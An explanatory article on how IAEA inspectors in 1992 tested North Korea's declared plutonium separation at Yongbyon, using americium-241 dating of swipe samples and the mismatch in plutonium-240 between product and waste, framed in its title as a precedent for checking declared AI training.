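# IAEA isotopic analysis of North Korea's plutonium in 1992, and what it suggests for checking declared AI training

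## What did North Korea declare in 1992, and what was the IAEA there to check?

In May 1992 North Korea gave its first full inventory of nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. North Korean officials said the country had separated about 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Over the following months the IAEA analysed samples from the nuclear complex at Yongbyon. The results pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and the plutonium did not match the waste that should have come from the same fuel. A long dispute followed, and the IAEA has never been able to confirm North Korea's account. This was an early case of inspectors testing a declared history against physical traces of what had actually happened. Checking a company's or a state's account of how it trained an AI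 system is a similar problem.

### From uranium to plutonium

Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but reactors that run on uranium make it as a by-product. Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 atom, the atom releases heat and two or three more neutrons. Some of those neutrons split more atoms and keep the reaction going. Uranium-238 atoms absorb others and then decay over several days into plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon designers want.

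Neutrons keep striking the new plutonium while the fuel is in the reactor. Some plutonium atoms split, others absorb a neutron and become plutonium-240, and a few absorb another and become plutonium-241. The plutonium's isotopic composition, the share of each isotope in it, therefore changes during irradiation. Engineers measure irradiation by burn-up, the energy produced per tonne of fuel, in megawatt-days per tonne (MWd/t). Fuel with a low burn-up contains little plutonium, but that plutonium is nearly pure plutonium-239. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), the most detailed early public account of the case, puts the upper limit for weapons-grade plutonium from this kind of reactor at about 800 to 1,000 MWd/t. Plutonium from fuel with a higher burn-up can still be used in a weapon, but it is less suitable.

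At this stage the plutonium cannot be used in a weapon, because it is inside used fuel that is mostly uranium and also contains fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms. A reprocessing plant separates these materials chemically by dissolving the fuel, extracting the plutonium from the solution and purifying it. The separated plutonium is called the product. The reprocessing waste contains the fission products and any traces of plutonium that the process did not extract. Each distinct period of reprocessing, with its own batch of fuel, is called a campaign.

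Those traces in the waste mattered because reprocessing does not separate plutonium-239 from plutonium-240, since isotopes of the same element behave almost identically in chemical reactions. If product and waste come from the same fuel, the plutonium in both should have the same isotopic composition.

### Three facilities at Yongbyon

Most of the argument concerns a small reactor that North Korea began to build around 1979 and started up in 1986. It is usually called the 5 MWe reactor, after its electrical output of five megawatts. Its heat output, which determines how much plutonium it makes, was about 25 megawatts, although outside estimates ranged from 20 to 30. *Reconstructing North Korea’s Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis* (Jung, Bosse and Göttsche, 2025) describes the reactor as well suited to making plutonium for weapons. It burns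 natural uranium, and uses graphite to slow its neutrons and carbon dioxide to carry off the heat. The design also suited a poor and isolated country, because other common designs need enriched uranium or heavy water, either of which North Korea would have had to import.

Judging by its design, the reactor could have been meant for generating electricity, making plutonium for weapons, or both. *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016) calls it a smaller version of the reactors at Calder Hall in Britain, a type Britain had used for both purposes. North Korea presented its reactor as the first step in an electricity programme.

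Albright gives a simple formula for how much weapons-grade plutonium such a reactor can make in a year:

plutonium (kg) = P × C × 365 × 0.0009

Here P is the reactor's heat output at full power, in megawatts, and C is the capacity factor, the fraction of a full year's output at that power that the reactor actually produced. The last number comes from a rule of thumb that each megawatt-day of heat yields about 0.9 grams of plutonium. At 25 megawatts and a capacity factor of 80 per cent, the formula gives 6.6 kilograms a year. Few people believed the reactor had run that well, least of all in its first years, when it had start-up problems.

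Before North Korea emptied the reactor in 1994, its core held about 48 tonnes of uranium in some 7,700 fuel rods. Each rod was about 50 centimetres long and 3 centimetres thick and weighed about 6.2 kilograms. Operators stacked the rods up to ten high in 812 vertical channels. The uranium was encased in a magnesium alloy cladding that breaks down in moisture, so operators cannot store the used fuel in a pond indefinitely and normally have to reprocess it. This gave North Korea a credible civilian reason to want a reprocessing plant, though it may have had other reasons too.

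The second facility was the plant, which North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory and began to build around 1987. It was 180 metres long and six storeys high. In 1992 it had one working line for dissolving fuel and for extracting and purifying plutonium. According to Albright, most observers thought that this line could have processed the reactor's entire core before inspectors arrived. North Korean officials said that they had gone from laboratory experiments to an industrial-scale plant without building a pilot plant. Western officials thought this possible, but some suspected that North Korea had a hidden pilot plant.

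The third facility was an older research reactor, the IRT, which the Soviet Union had supplied along with a set of hot cells, shielded rooms where technicians handle radioactive material by remote control. The IRT had been under IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection, since 1977. North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a few grams of plutonium from IRT fuel in 1975, and later cited that separation as an explanation for the agency's findings.

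### A safeguards agreement almost five years late

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 December 1985. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an excerpt from the agency's official history, repeats the widespread report that the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for supplying power reactors, which it never delivered. The treaty allowed 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea attached political conditions, and its agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992.

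By then the 5 MWe reactor had been running for about six years without inspection. If the agreement had come into force on time, in mid-1987, inspectors could have monitored the reactor for most of that period. Instead, they had to reconstruct the reactor's history from records, interviews and samples.

The agreement required North Korea to submit an initial report declaring all its nuclear material under safeguards, which it did on 4 May 1992. According to Fischer, the report contained some surprises. The IAEA had officially known only of the IRT and a small critical assembly, a device for low-power reactor experiments. The report added the 5 MWe reactor, a fuel fabrication plant, the Radiochemical Laboratory and two much larger gas-graphite reactors under construction, of 50 and 200 megawatts-electric. American intelligence had already spotted the 5 MWe reactor during its construction,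 and newspapers had written about a suspected separation plant in 1989. But North Korea had now declared these facilities itself and admitted to making plutonium.

Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, visited from 11 to 16 May with a delegation. They toured the reactors and the Radiochemical Laboratory, and North Korean officials explained what they had done there. Blix judged the laboratory building about 80 per cent complete, with only about 40 per cent of its equipment installed. Officials said they had ordered the rest. They also gave IAEA staff a standing invitation to visit any site in the country, including sites missing from the initial report.

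North Korea and Blix disagreed from the start about what to call the plant. On 15 May, while Blix was still in the country, a North Korean diplomat in Beijing named Li Sam Ro made the first public admission that North Korea had produced plutonium. The Los Angeles Times' *North Korea Says It Made Plutonium* quotes Li as calling the facility "not a plant, not a factory, but a small device for experimental purposes". Blix said the building would count as a reprocessing plant in the IAEA's terms once it was finished. In June he told a briefing in Vienna that it was a factory, according to press reports translated in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Proliferation Issues* (1992), a US government digest of foreign media. According to Blix, North Korea answered that it had no guaranteed supply of nuclear fuel or advanced technology from abroad and therefore needed a complete fuel cycle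 of its own.

### Correctness and completeness

Inspections began in the same month. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) gives their purpose as verifying the correctness of the initial report and assessing its completeness. A report is correct if what the state has declared is true, and complete if the state has declared everything that it should have. If the report lists a container of plutonium, inspectors can weigh it, measure its isotopic composition and compare the results with the entry, but this doesn't show whether the state has left out a second container in another building.

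Completeness is much harder to establish, because inspectors have to rule out things that nobody has shown them. They can calculate how much material the known facilities should have produced and compare that with the declared stock, but they need to know how the facilities ran. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* notes that details of a state's past activities are useful, but that states have no legal obligation to provide them. It also describes the IAEA's similar work in South Africa in 1992 and 1993. South Africa handed over thousands of pages of documents on its production of highly enriched uranium, the other main material for nuclear weapons. The agency found the declared stock consistent with the operating history, but could not strictly rule out that South Africa had made more. Inspectors declared the uranium fully accounted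 for only after a further measurement of the waste, which took several years.

North Korea supplied few operating records. In June 1992, before any discrepancy was known, Blix said that the completeness of the initial report remained difficult to verify.

### One campaign, a few damaged rods

North Korea declared that its Radiochemical Laboratory had run only one reprocessing campaign, in the spring of 1990, using fuel rods from the 5 MWe reactor. It said operators had removed those rods because their cladding was damaged during operation, and that the rest of the first core, the fuel loaded when the reactor started up, was still in place. North Korea presented inspectors with the plutonium product and with waste solutions that it said came from the same campaign. According to IPPNW (2023), an international federation of physicians opposed to nuclear weapons, the declaration dated the rods'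 removal to a shutdown of about 100 days in 1989 and the reprocessing to March 1990.

Parts of this are easy to believe. According to Braun and colleagues, Ri Hong Sop, the director of the Yongbyon centre, later told visitors from Stanford University that an uneven flow of neutrons had overheated the lower part of the core in the early years and that fuel rods had often failed. Ri was a North Korean official, so his statement is not independent confirmation, but American officials also told Albright that the reactor had run badly at first. Some rods were almost certainly damaged, but it was unclear whether operators had removed only those. Jung and colleagues still treat this as unresolved, writing that North Korea may have discharged part or all of the core in 1989.

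Accounts differ on how much plutonium North Korea declared. Officials gave a round figure of "about 100 grams" during Blix's visit. According to Albright, the rods behind that figure had contained about 130 grams, of which the operators recovered about 90 and lost about 40 to the waste and the equipment. A loss of 30 per cent is high, though Albright considers it possible for a plant that is just starting up. Fischer writes that North Korea showed the IAEA "less than 100 grams". *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* gives 84 grams, drawing on a book that Albright and Kevin O'Neill published in 2000. It links the 84 grams to the fuel rods, but the number makes more sense as the weight of the recovered product, since it is close to 90 and far below 130. If so, 100, 90 and 84 grams all describe the same quantity of recovered product, with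 differing precision.

One account is harder to reconcile with the others. In *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*, an essay on an arms control blog, Lewis writes that North Korea claimed to have separated 62 grams of plutonium from about 90 grams in 86 broken rods, whereas Albright gives 90 grams as the amount recovered. Both sets of figures imply that the plant recovered 69 per cent of the plutonium, so perhaps someone subtracted the losses twice, but neither account gives enough detail to be sure.

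The number of rods also differs, because Albright had no count and calculated one from the amount of plutonium. Fuel with the burn-up that the IAEA's samples suggested holds a little under 0.3 kilograms of plutonium per tonne, so 130 grams of plutonium corresponds to about 450 kilograms of fuel, or roughly 70 rods. None of these differences affects the larger dispute. Whether North Korea reprocessed 70 rods or 86, it was admitting to about one per cent of the core and roughly a tenth of a kilogram of plutonium.

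### Grams or kilograms

A tenth of a kilogram is far too little for a bomb. Albright estimates that a weapon could require up to 10 kilograms of separated plutonium. About half of that ends up in the device, and the rest is lost during manufacturing, although a careful operator can recover most of it. North Korea's declared plutonium was thus about two per cent of what one device would contain. A country might separate such a small amount to learn the chemistry, which is how North Korea described its work.

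An error of a few dozen grams could come from poor bookkeeping or a forgotten experiment, but several kilograms of undeclared plutonium might have been enough for a bomb. At the plutonium concentration that Albright uses, 5 kilograms would take about 2,800 rods before any losses in processing, or more than a third of the reactor core. North Korea could not have removed that many rods in an incidental repair. It would have had to unload a large part of the reactor, put in fresh fuel, run the reprocessing plant for much longer and hide all of it from the IAEA. When the agency's senior staff visited in January 1993, they told North Korea that they could not exclude additional plutonium, in "grams or kilograms".

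The IAEA could begin testing North Korea's account without finding hidden plutonium, because a single campaign on one small batch of fuel would have left a predictable pattern. The plutonium in the product and the plutonium in the waste should have had the same isotopic composition. That composition should have matched the burn-up that North Korea declared for the damaged rods, and all the plutonium should have dated from the spring of 1990. Inspectors collected product, waste and material caught in the processing equipment at the Radiochemical Laboratory. North Korean technicians had made no preparations for sampling the most radioactive waste and had to improvise a way to reach it. Their officials said this exposed some of the staff to excessive radiation doses. The samples went to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria and to affiliated laboratories in Europe and the United States.

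## How did the IAEA work out when plutonium had been separated?

Newly purified plutonium contains almost no americium, another radioactive metal. Americium then builds up as one of the plutonium isotopes decays into it at a known rate. The amount of americium in a sample therefore shows roughly when the plutonium was last purified. If the declared campaign of spring 1990 was the only one, all the purified plutonium in the Radiochemical Laboratory should have been about the same age, including the plutonium in dust on the equipment.

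### Where the samples came from

Inspectors sampled the product, the waste and the material stuck in the equipment. They also took swipe samples by wiping surfaces with clean pieces of cloth or paper to pick up dust, then sealing each piece in a bag.

North Korean officials chose which containers of product and waste to present, but they had much less control over the dust that the process had scattered. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a background paper for the US Congress, explains that even thorough washing is unlikely to remove all the particles. People, equipment and air currents carry some of them into neighbouring rooms.

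The most useful swipes came from the glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets with long gloves fixed into the walls so that workers can handle plutonium without breathing it in. Workers at Yongbyon used them at the end of the process to turn the purified plutonium solution into a solid oxide. According to Albright, inspectors swiped both inside the glove boxes and next to them. IPPNW mentions samples from hot cells instead, but Albright is specific about the glove boxes and drew on conversations with IAEA officials.

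The glove boxes' position at the end of the line mattered because extraction removes most of the americium from the plutonium. Used fuel already contains some americium when it reaches a reprocessing plant. During extraction, the plutonium and uranium move into an organic liquid, while most of the americium stays in the acid with the fission products. The plutonium therefore reaches the glove boxes with very little americium, and nearly all the americium that inspectors later find there must have formed after separation. The same simple calculation does not work on the waste, which also contains the older americium, but researchers have since developed other ways of analysing waste.

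An IAEA official told Albright that North Korea's operators were willing to sample even the highly radioactive waste. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, former IAEA staff recall that North Korea also agreed to swipes voluntarily, at a time when the IAEA could not insist on them. "They didn't know how powerful it was," one former staff member says. Albright (2000), in *Presentations by David Albright*, also thinks that the methods surprised the North Koreans, and that the IAEA's traditional checks might have missed the discrepancies.

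This makes the swipes better evidence, because people who do not know that a test exists are unlikely to have prepared a surface to pass it. Few others could have obtained these samples. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) points out that the United States, despite its satellites, would almost certainly not have been able to visit these facilities itself.

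### A method from Iraq

The IAEA had learned how useful dust samples could be only a year earlier, in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors mostly checked the nuclear material that states had declared. The agreement that ended the war let them search Iraq for a weapons programme, but by the time they arrived, Iraq had removed much of the most incriminating equipment and invented explanations for the rest. Inspectors took swipes from machinery and buildings, and collected soil, plants and water outside. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the first eight inspections in 1991 produced 464 samples of non-nuclear materials and 389 of nuclear material.

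Some of the samples contained uranium whose isotopic composition matched nothing Iraq had declared. Some of this uranium had so little uranium-235 that it could only have come from laser separation or electromagnetic separation, an old method that used a lot of energy and that nobody was known to be using any more. Experts took some time to accept that Iraq had chosen the electromagnetic method. After three inspections, the evidence was strong enough that Iraqi officials had to admit to the programme.

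Donohue and Zeisler (1992), two scientists who worked on the Iraqi samples, write that the laboratories had to design their procedures for speed and selectivity rather than for the best possible precision, their usual aim. Analysts usually made a quick first measurement to find the samples that contained uranium, plutonium or other radioactive elements, and then concentrated on those.

When the North Korean inspections began in May 1992, the method was still new and the IAEA could not carry out all of it alone, so it sent the swipes from Yongbyon to laboratories in its member countries. The IAEA's own laboratory at Seibersdorf had long experience with ordinary safeguards samples, which contain plenty of nuclear material to measure. Swipes contain far less, and a stray particle from someone's clothing can contaminate them. In Iraq, a scientist from an American national laboratory had apparently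 carried particles from the laboratory to several sites, where inspectors collected them by mistake. The IAEA was still building a clean room for such samples in 1995.

In *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (IAEA Bulletin, 2002), Donohue, who later ran the finished clean laboratory, describes the IAEA's precautions against contamination. Staff prepare the swipes in filtered air and check that they are clean. Inspectors take several swipes at each spot so that different laboratories can measure the same dust. The IAEA also includes blank samples and samples of known composition without telling the analysts which they are. It introduced most of these precautions after the North Korean inspections, so the 1992 samples could have been contaminated. But contamination is a bigger concern where plutonium is scarce. Inside glove boxes that had handled the plant's entire output, particles of the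 plant's own plutonium should have far outnumbered any stray particles from abroad.

### How little plutonium was enough

Albright writes that the technique could detect several femtograms of plutonium. A femtogram is a millionth of a billionth of a gram, or about 2.5 million plutonium atoms. A particle one micrometre across, much too small to see, contains a few thousand femtograms of plutonium, or roughly 10 billion atoms.

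Dating the plutonium is harder than detecting it because only a small share is plutonium-241, the isotope that decays into americium. Albright puts that share at less than 0.5 per cent for plutonium from North Korea's reactors. A particle with 10 billion plutonium atoms would therefore have contained at most 50 million atoms of plutonium-241. After a little over two years, about a tenth of those would have decayed, leaving at most 5 million atoms of americium. A Los Alamos scientist told the Office of Technology Assessment that a good mass spectrometer, the main instrument for this work, could detect about 200,000 americium atoms. A single particle could therefore be enough, but its americium would have been much closer to the detection limit than its plutonium. Larger particles, or all the dust on a swipe together, would have given analysts more americium to measure.

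Analysts can analyze a swipe in two ways. In bulk analysis, they dissolve the whole swipe and measure everything on it together, which gives an average. In particle analysis, they pick out individual specks and measure each one. Particle analysis takes longer and costs more, partly because most of the dust is ordinary dirt.

Technicians at a US Air Force laboratory fixed the particles to a sheet of clear plastic and put the sheet in a reactor. Neutrons split some of the uranium and plutonium atoms, and the fragments left tracks in the plastic. Under a microscope, the technicians could see from the tracks which particles were worth analysing.

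### Weighing atoms

A mass spectrometer separates isotopes by mass. In the type the IAEA relied on for very small samples, a technician places the material on a thin metal filament and heats it with an electric current until it evaporates. The atoms become electrically charged and pass through a magnetic field, which bends their paths. Light atoms curve more sharply than heavy ones, so plutonium-239, plutonium-240 and plutonium-241 arrive at different places. The instrument counts the atoms arriving at each place, which gives the isotopic composition directly.

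An ordinary mass spectrometer cannot tell plutonium-241 from americium-241, the isotope it decays into, which is a problem when dating plutonium. When plutonium-241 decays, one of its neutrons turns into a proton and the atom emits an electron. The number of particles in the nucleus stays the same, and the mass barely changes. If an analyst put an untreated sample into the machine, the americium would show up as extra plutonium-241.

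A laboratory can solve this problem by dissolving the sample, separating the americium from the plutonium chemically, and measuring each on its own. The separation works because the two elements react differently. Some material is lost in the process, and the losses may differ between the two elements. To correct for this, the analyst adds a known amount of a rare isotope of each element before the separation. For example, an analyst might add 100 million atoms of americium-243, an isotope that was not in the sample. If the spectrometer then counts 20 atoms of americium-243 for every atom of americium-241, the sample must have contained 5 million atoms of americium-241. Losing half of the americium during the separation would not change this result, because both isotopes would be lost in equal proportion.

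The IAEA Bulletin describes another way to measure individual particles. An electron microscope fires electrons at a particle, and the particle gives off X-rays whose energies depend on the elements in it. Plutonium and americium produce different X-rays, so the method can tell them apart even when their atoms have equal masses. But it cannot distinguish isotopes of one element, so it gives the ratio of americium to all the plutonium. To get an age, the analyst also needs to know what fraction of the plutonium is plutonium-241.

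The estimate of plutonium-241's share has to be fairly accurate. If plutonium is two and a quarter years old and contains 0.4 per cent plutonium-241, an analyst who assumed 0.5 per cent would underestimate its age by about five months. The laboratories therefore needed the plutonium's isotopic composition even when they only wanted to know when it had been separated.

### The dating equation

The calculation itself needs only the law of radioactive decay. Suppose that a freshly purified sample contains N atoms of plutonium-241 and no americium. After t years, the number of plutonium-241 atoms left is

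Pu-241 = N × e^(−λt)

where λ is the decay constant, the fraction of the atoms that decays per year at any moment. It equals 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by the half-life.

Every plutonium-241 atom that has decayed is now an atom of americium-241. If Am stands for the number of americium-241 atoms, the original number must therefore be the sum of the two:

N = Pu-241 + Am

Putting this into the first equation and dividing both sides by the amount of plutonium-241 gives

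1 + Am/Pu-241 = e^(λt)

and taking logarithms gives the age:

t = (1/λ) × ln(1 + Am/Pu-241)

The plutonium's age depends only on the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241, so an analyst does not need to know how much plutonium the plant made, how much of it settled on the surface or how much the swipe picked up. A speck of dust gives the same age as a gram of product, provided that it contains enough atoms to count.

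The equation ignores the decay of americium-241 itself. Albright gives its half-life as 458 years, and the accepted value today is about 433. With either value, less than half a per cent of the americium would have decayed within three years, so the simplification has a negligible effect here.

The half-life of plutonium-241 matters more. Albright used 13.2 years, which makes λ about 0.053 per year. Later measurements put it at about 14.3 years, which lowers λ to 0.0485. Since the calculated age is proportional to the half-life, the old figure makes every sample look about 8 per cent younger than the new one does. For two-year-old plutonium, the difference is a little under two months. That could matter in deciding whether a campaign took place in March or May, but changing the half-life moves all the dates in the same direction and cannot make one campaign look like several.

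### What a laboratory would have seen in 1992

The figures below are illustrative, not the IAEA's measurements. They show the ratios that the equation predicts for plutonium purified on 1 April of each year and measured on 1 July 1992. The ratios use today's half-life, and the last column shows the age an analyst would have calculated from the same ratio with the older half-life.

| Purified in | True age (years) | Plutonium-241 remaining | Am/Pu-241 ratio | Age with 13.2-year half-life |
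|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1991 | 1.25 | 94% | 0.06 | 1.15 |
| Spring 1990 | 2.25 | 90% | 0.115 | 2.08 |
| Spring 1989 | 3.25 | 85% | 0.17 | 3.00 |

If North Korea's declaration was right, every sample of purified plutonium should have had a ratio close to 0.115. A campaign a year earlier would have raised the ratio by about half, and one a year later would have cut it by nearly half. A laboratory can measure isotopes to within a few per cent, and even a 10 per cent error in the ratio would move the 1990 date by only about two and a half months. The analysts could therefore tell one year from the next without great precision, which helps to explain why such a new technique could produce a usable result.

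This method can give the wrong date when a sample contains plutonium from more than one campaign. Suppose a plant ran in the spring of 1989 and again in the spring of 1991, and a swipe picked up equal amounts of plutonium from each, with the same share of plutonium-241 at purification. The mixture would have a ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 of about 0.114. The equation would then give an age of 2.23 years, which puts separation within about nine days of 1 April 1990. An inspector with only this sample would conclude that North Korea had told the truth about the date, even though the plant had separated no plutonium in 1990.

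A different mixture would give a different false date. Three parts of 1991 plutonium mixed with one part of 1989 plutonium would appear to date from the autumn of 1990. The isotopic composition of the batches also affects the apparent date, because plutonium from fuel with a higher burn-up contains more plutonium-241 and so counts for more in the average.

Once operators have dissolved and stirred a container of product, it has only one average age. But a dust particle that settled in a corner of a glove box in 1989 can stay there while workers process another batch in 1991, and an analyst who measures particles from the two batches separately gets a date for each. The IAEA therefore needed separate samples from different places, and particle analysis was worth the expense.

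The ratio in a mixture always lies between the ratios of its ingredients, so the apparent date must fall between the oldest and the newest purification. For example, mixing plutonium from 1990 and 1991 cannot give an apparent date of 1989. The earliest and latest dates are therefore the most informative, because a date in the middle could come from a real campaign or from a blend.

### 1989, 1990 and 1991

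The discrepancies began to emerge in July 1992, about two months after the inspections started. Albright writes that the IAEA's measurements of the swipes were consistent with separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. IPPNW puts it more strongly, saying the IAEA concluded that North Korea must have reprocessed at least three times. In his official history, Fischer writes only that the analyses showed "several" campaigns.

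The IAEA was more guarded in public. In its April 1993 report to its member states and the United Nations, it summarised the main differences without giving any years, saying that the product, the waste and the declared history of the fuel did not agree with one another or with a single campaign. The three years are better known from Albright's account, which gives the method and the conclusion but no individual ratios or margins of error, so a reader cannot tell how many samples pointed to each year or how tightly the results clustered.

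Mixing plutonium separated at different times produces an intermediate date. So if the measured dates of 1989 and 1991 were sound, someone had purified plutonium at least twice, once no later than 1989 and once no earlier than 1991. A date of 1990 would not by itself prove a third campaign, since a blend of the other two could produce it. But North Korea had itself declared a campaign in the spring of 1990, so the total is three unless that declaration was also false.

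The method also dates the latest chemical purification, which may not be the first. If operators had extracted plutonium from the fuel in 1990, then dissolved and repurified some of it in 1991, the second purification would have removed the americium that had built up since the first. The glove boxes could then have contained plutonium dated to 1991 even though the plant had processed no new fuel that year. North Korea would still have left an operation out of its account, but one that might have added nothing to its stock of plutonium. The dates alone also don't show how much plutonium the operators handled each year, since a swipe picks up only a minute fraction of it.

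Repeated purification can only make plutonium look younger, so it does not help to explain the 1989 date. Anyone who argues that there was only one campaign, in 1990, would have to explain why some of the plutonium looked older than it was.

### Could leftover americium explain the dates?

One possible explanation is poor purification. The dating equation assumes that the plutonium contained no americium just after separation, but no real plant removes all of it. North Korea's plant was new and had recovered plutonium poorly, so it might have removed americium poorly too.

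The equation shows how large the effect would be. If the purified plutonium began with a ratio r of americium-241 to plutonium-241, the age comes out too high by a fixed amount:

extra age = (1/λ) × ln(1 + r)

To make plutonium separated in the spring of 1990 look as if it had been separated in the spring of 1989, r, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 just after separation, would have to be about 0.05. If the ratio in the dissolved fuel were 0.08, about what a year and a half of decay produces, leaving a tenth of that americium in the plutonium would make it look about two months too old. To make it look a whole year too old, the plant would have had to leave in more than 60 per cent of the americium, a very poor result for a process that normally sends americium to the waste.

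Leftover americium can only make plutonium look older than it is. It might conceivably push a 1990 date back to 1989, but it can't bring one forward to 1991. A trace of much older plutonium would have a similar effect. North Korea said it had separated a few grams in 1975, and by 1992 plutonium of that age would have contained more americium-241 than plutonium-241, so a small amount of it in a swipe could make newer plutonium look too old.

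### The cleaning solvents

A more serious objection was that cleaning could have changed the dust. According to Albright, the operators used solvents to clean the insides of the glove boxes after converting the plutonium solution into oxide. Plutonium and americium are chemically different, so a solvent might dissolve one more readily than the other. The ratio of the two in the remaining dust would then differ from the ratio in the dust that first settled there, and the equation would give the wrong date.

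Unlike leftover americium, the solvent could shift the dates either way. The remaining dust would look too old if the solvent had removed a larger share of the plutonium than of the americium, and too young if it had done the reverse. In principle, a single batch from 1990 could leave dust that seemed to date from 1989 on some surfaces and from 1991 on others.

The effect would need to be large, however. On the illustrative figures above, the ratio would have to rise from 0.115 to 0.17 to make plutonium separated in 1990 appear to date from 1989. Even if the solvent removed no americium, it would have to remove about a third of the plutonium. To make the same plutonium appear to date from 1991, the ratio would have to fall to about 0.06, so the solvent would have to remove nearly half of the americium without removing any plutonium. A single cleaning routine would also have to produce opposite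 results on different surfaces. This is possible, since operators may use more than one solvent and dust may contain plutonium in different chemical forms, but it would require several coincidences.

The IAEA had also swiped nearby areas where the operators had never used solvents. Those samples showed the same type of inconsistencies as the ones from inside the glove boxes. If the solvents had created the discrepancies, samples from the uncleaned surfaces should have matched North Korea's declaration.

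This is a good control, but it depends on knowing which surfaces the operators had cleaned, and Albright does not explain how the IAEA established that. He accepts that the results were "not incontrovertible", but reports that the agency was confident North Korea had run more campaigns than it declared. After the first discrepancies appeared, the IAEA took more samples and asked for the plant's operating records, which could have shown when the glove boxes were in use and how workers had cleaned them. The main inconsistencies remained at the end of its fourth inspection.

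In any case, cleaning could not explain all the discrepancies. A solvent may separate americium from plutonium, but it has almost no effect on the proportions of plutonium-239 and plutonium-240, which also did not match North Korea's account.

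## Why did the plutonium and the waste not match?

Reprocessing does not separate plutonium isotopes, so the product and waste from a single campaign should have had the same isotopic composition. But at Yongbyon, plutonium-240 made up about 2.4 per cent of the plutonium in the product and about 2.25 per cent of the plutonium in the waste.

Inspectors could compare the isotopes in the plutonium and the waste without knowing how much plutonium the plant had lost or when it had run. If 2.4 per cent of the plutonium in the declared fuel was plutonium-240, the same should have been true of the 90 grams that North Korea said it had recovered and the 40 grams it said it had lost. The size of the loss would not have changed this. Two years in a tank would hardly have changed the proportions either, because plutonium-240 has a half-life of about 6,560 years and plutonium-239 one of about 24,000.

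### Why plutonium-240 increases with burn-up

About three in ten of the plutonium-239 atoms that absorb a neutron become plutonium-240, and the rest split. *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, 2021) explains that the amount of plutonium in a reactor depends on the fluence, the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre during irradiation.

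A simple approximation shows what this does to the isotopic composition. Let U be the number of uranium-238 atoms in the fuel and F the fluence. Let a be the chance, per unit of fluence, that a uranium-238 atom becomes plutonium-239, and b the chance that a plutonium-239 atom becomes plutonium-240. While the burn-up is low,

Pu-239 ≈ U × a × F

Pu-240 ≈ U × a × b × F² / 2

Plutonium-240 depends on the square of the fluence because an atom has to absorb two neutrons in turn. The factor of one half is there because plutonium-239 forms gradually, so the average atom of it has been exposed to only half of the total fluence. Dividing the second line by the first gives

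Pu-240 / Pu-239 ≈ b × F / 2

The ratio is therefore proportional to the fluence. It is also roughly proportional to burn-up, because the same neutrons that make plutonium also split uranium atoms and release heat. The figures that Albright uses for gas-graphite reactors, which come from US government studies, follow this pattern closely:

| Burn-up (MWd/t) | Plutonium-240 share |
|---|---|
| 300 | 2.25% |
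| 330 | 2.5% |
| 400 | about 3% |
| 600 | 4.3% |
| 800 | 5.6% |

Up to a burnup of 400 MWd/t, each additional 100 MWd/t raises the plutonium-240 share by about 0.75 percentage points. The increase then slows slightly, partly because some of the plutonium-240 turns into plutonium-241.

On this scale, the 2.4 per cent in the product corresponds to a burn-up of about 320 MWd/t, and the 2.25 per cent in the waste to about 300. At full power the reactor produced about half a megawatt of heat per tonne of fuel, so an average rod would have taken about 40 days to go from the lower burn-up to the higher.

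Rods from the same core can differ by much more than that. Albright writes that fuel at the centre of a core normally has several times the burn-up of fuel near the edge. Two rods loaded and unloaded on the same days can therefore contain plutonium of quite different compositions. Any extra plutonium at Yongbyon could have come from either another reactor or other rods in the 5 MWe reactor.

### How solid are the two figures?

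Malte Göttsche, a physicist who studies nuclear verification, gives the plutonium-240 figures of 2.4 and 2.25 per cent in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*. He took them from *Solving the North Korean Nuclear Puzzle*, a book published in 2000 by Albright's institute, ISIS. Albright's 1994 article gives only a range for the IAEA's samples, about 2.25 to 2.5 per cent, and does not say which samples had more plutonium-240. Göttsche's figures fall within that range, but this is not independent confirmation because both accounts come from Albright or his institute.

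Demetrius Perricos, who took part in the North Korean inspections, recalls in the PNNL oral history that Blix used to say of the mismatch, "there are two gloves and they don't fit".

The difference of 0.15 percentage points is about 6 per cent of the product's plutonium-240. Whether that is large depends on how accurate the measurements were. Neither Albright nor Göttsche gives a margin of error, and the IAEA's April 1993 report describes the discrepancy without isotopic figures. If each measurement had a standard error of 1 per cent of its value, the gap would be more than four times the combined error, and chance would be very unlikely to explain it. With errors of 3 per cent, the gap would be only about one and a half times the combined error, which is weak evidence. The smaller error is more plausible, because product and waste solutions contain far more plutonium than a speck of dust,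 and a mass spectrometer can normally measure such samples to well within 1 per cent. But this judgement rests on what laboratories can usually do, as no published figure shows how accurate these measurements were.

Even if the measurements were accurate, a single campaign could in principle have produced the gap. Plants often dissolve fuel in several loads, and the average burn-up may differ between loads. Suppose the declared 130 grams came from two equal loads, with 2.15 per cent plutonium-240 in the first and 2.55 per cent in the second. If the operators lost 30 grams from the first load while they were learning and only 10 grams from the second, the plutonium in the waste would be 2.25 per cent plutonium-240 and the product just under 2.4 per cent, even though all of it came from the declared rods.

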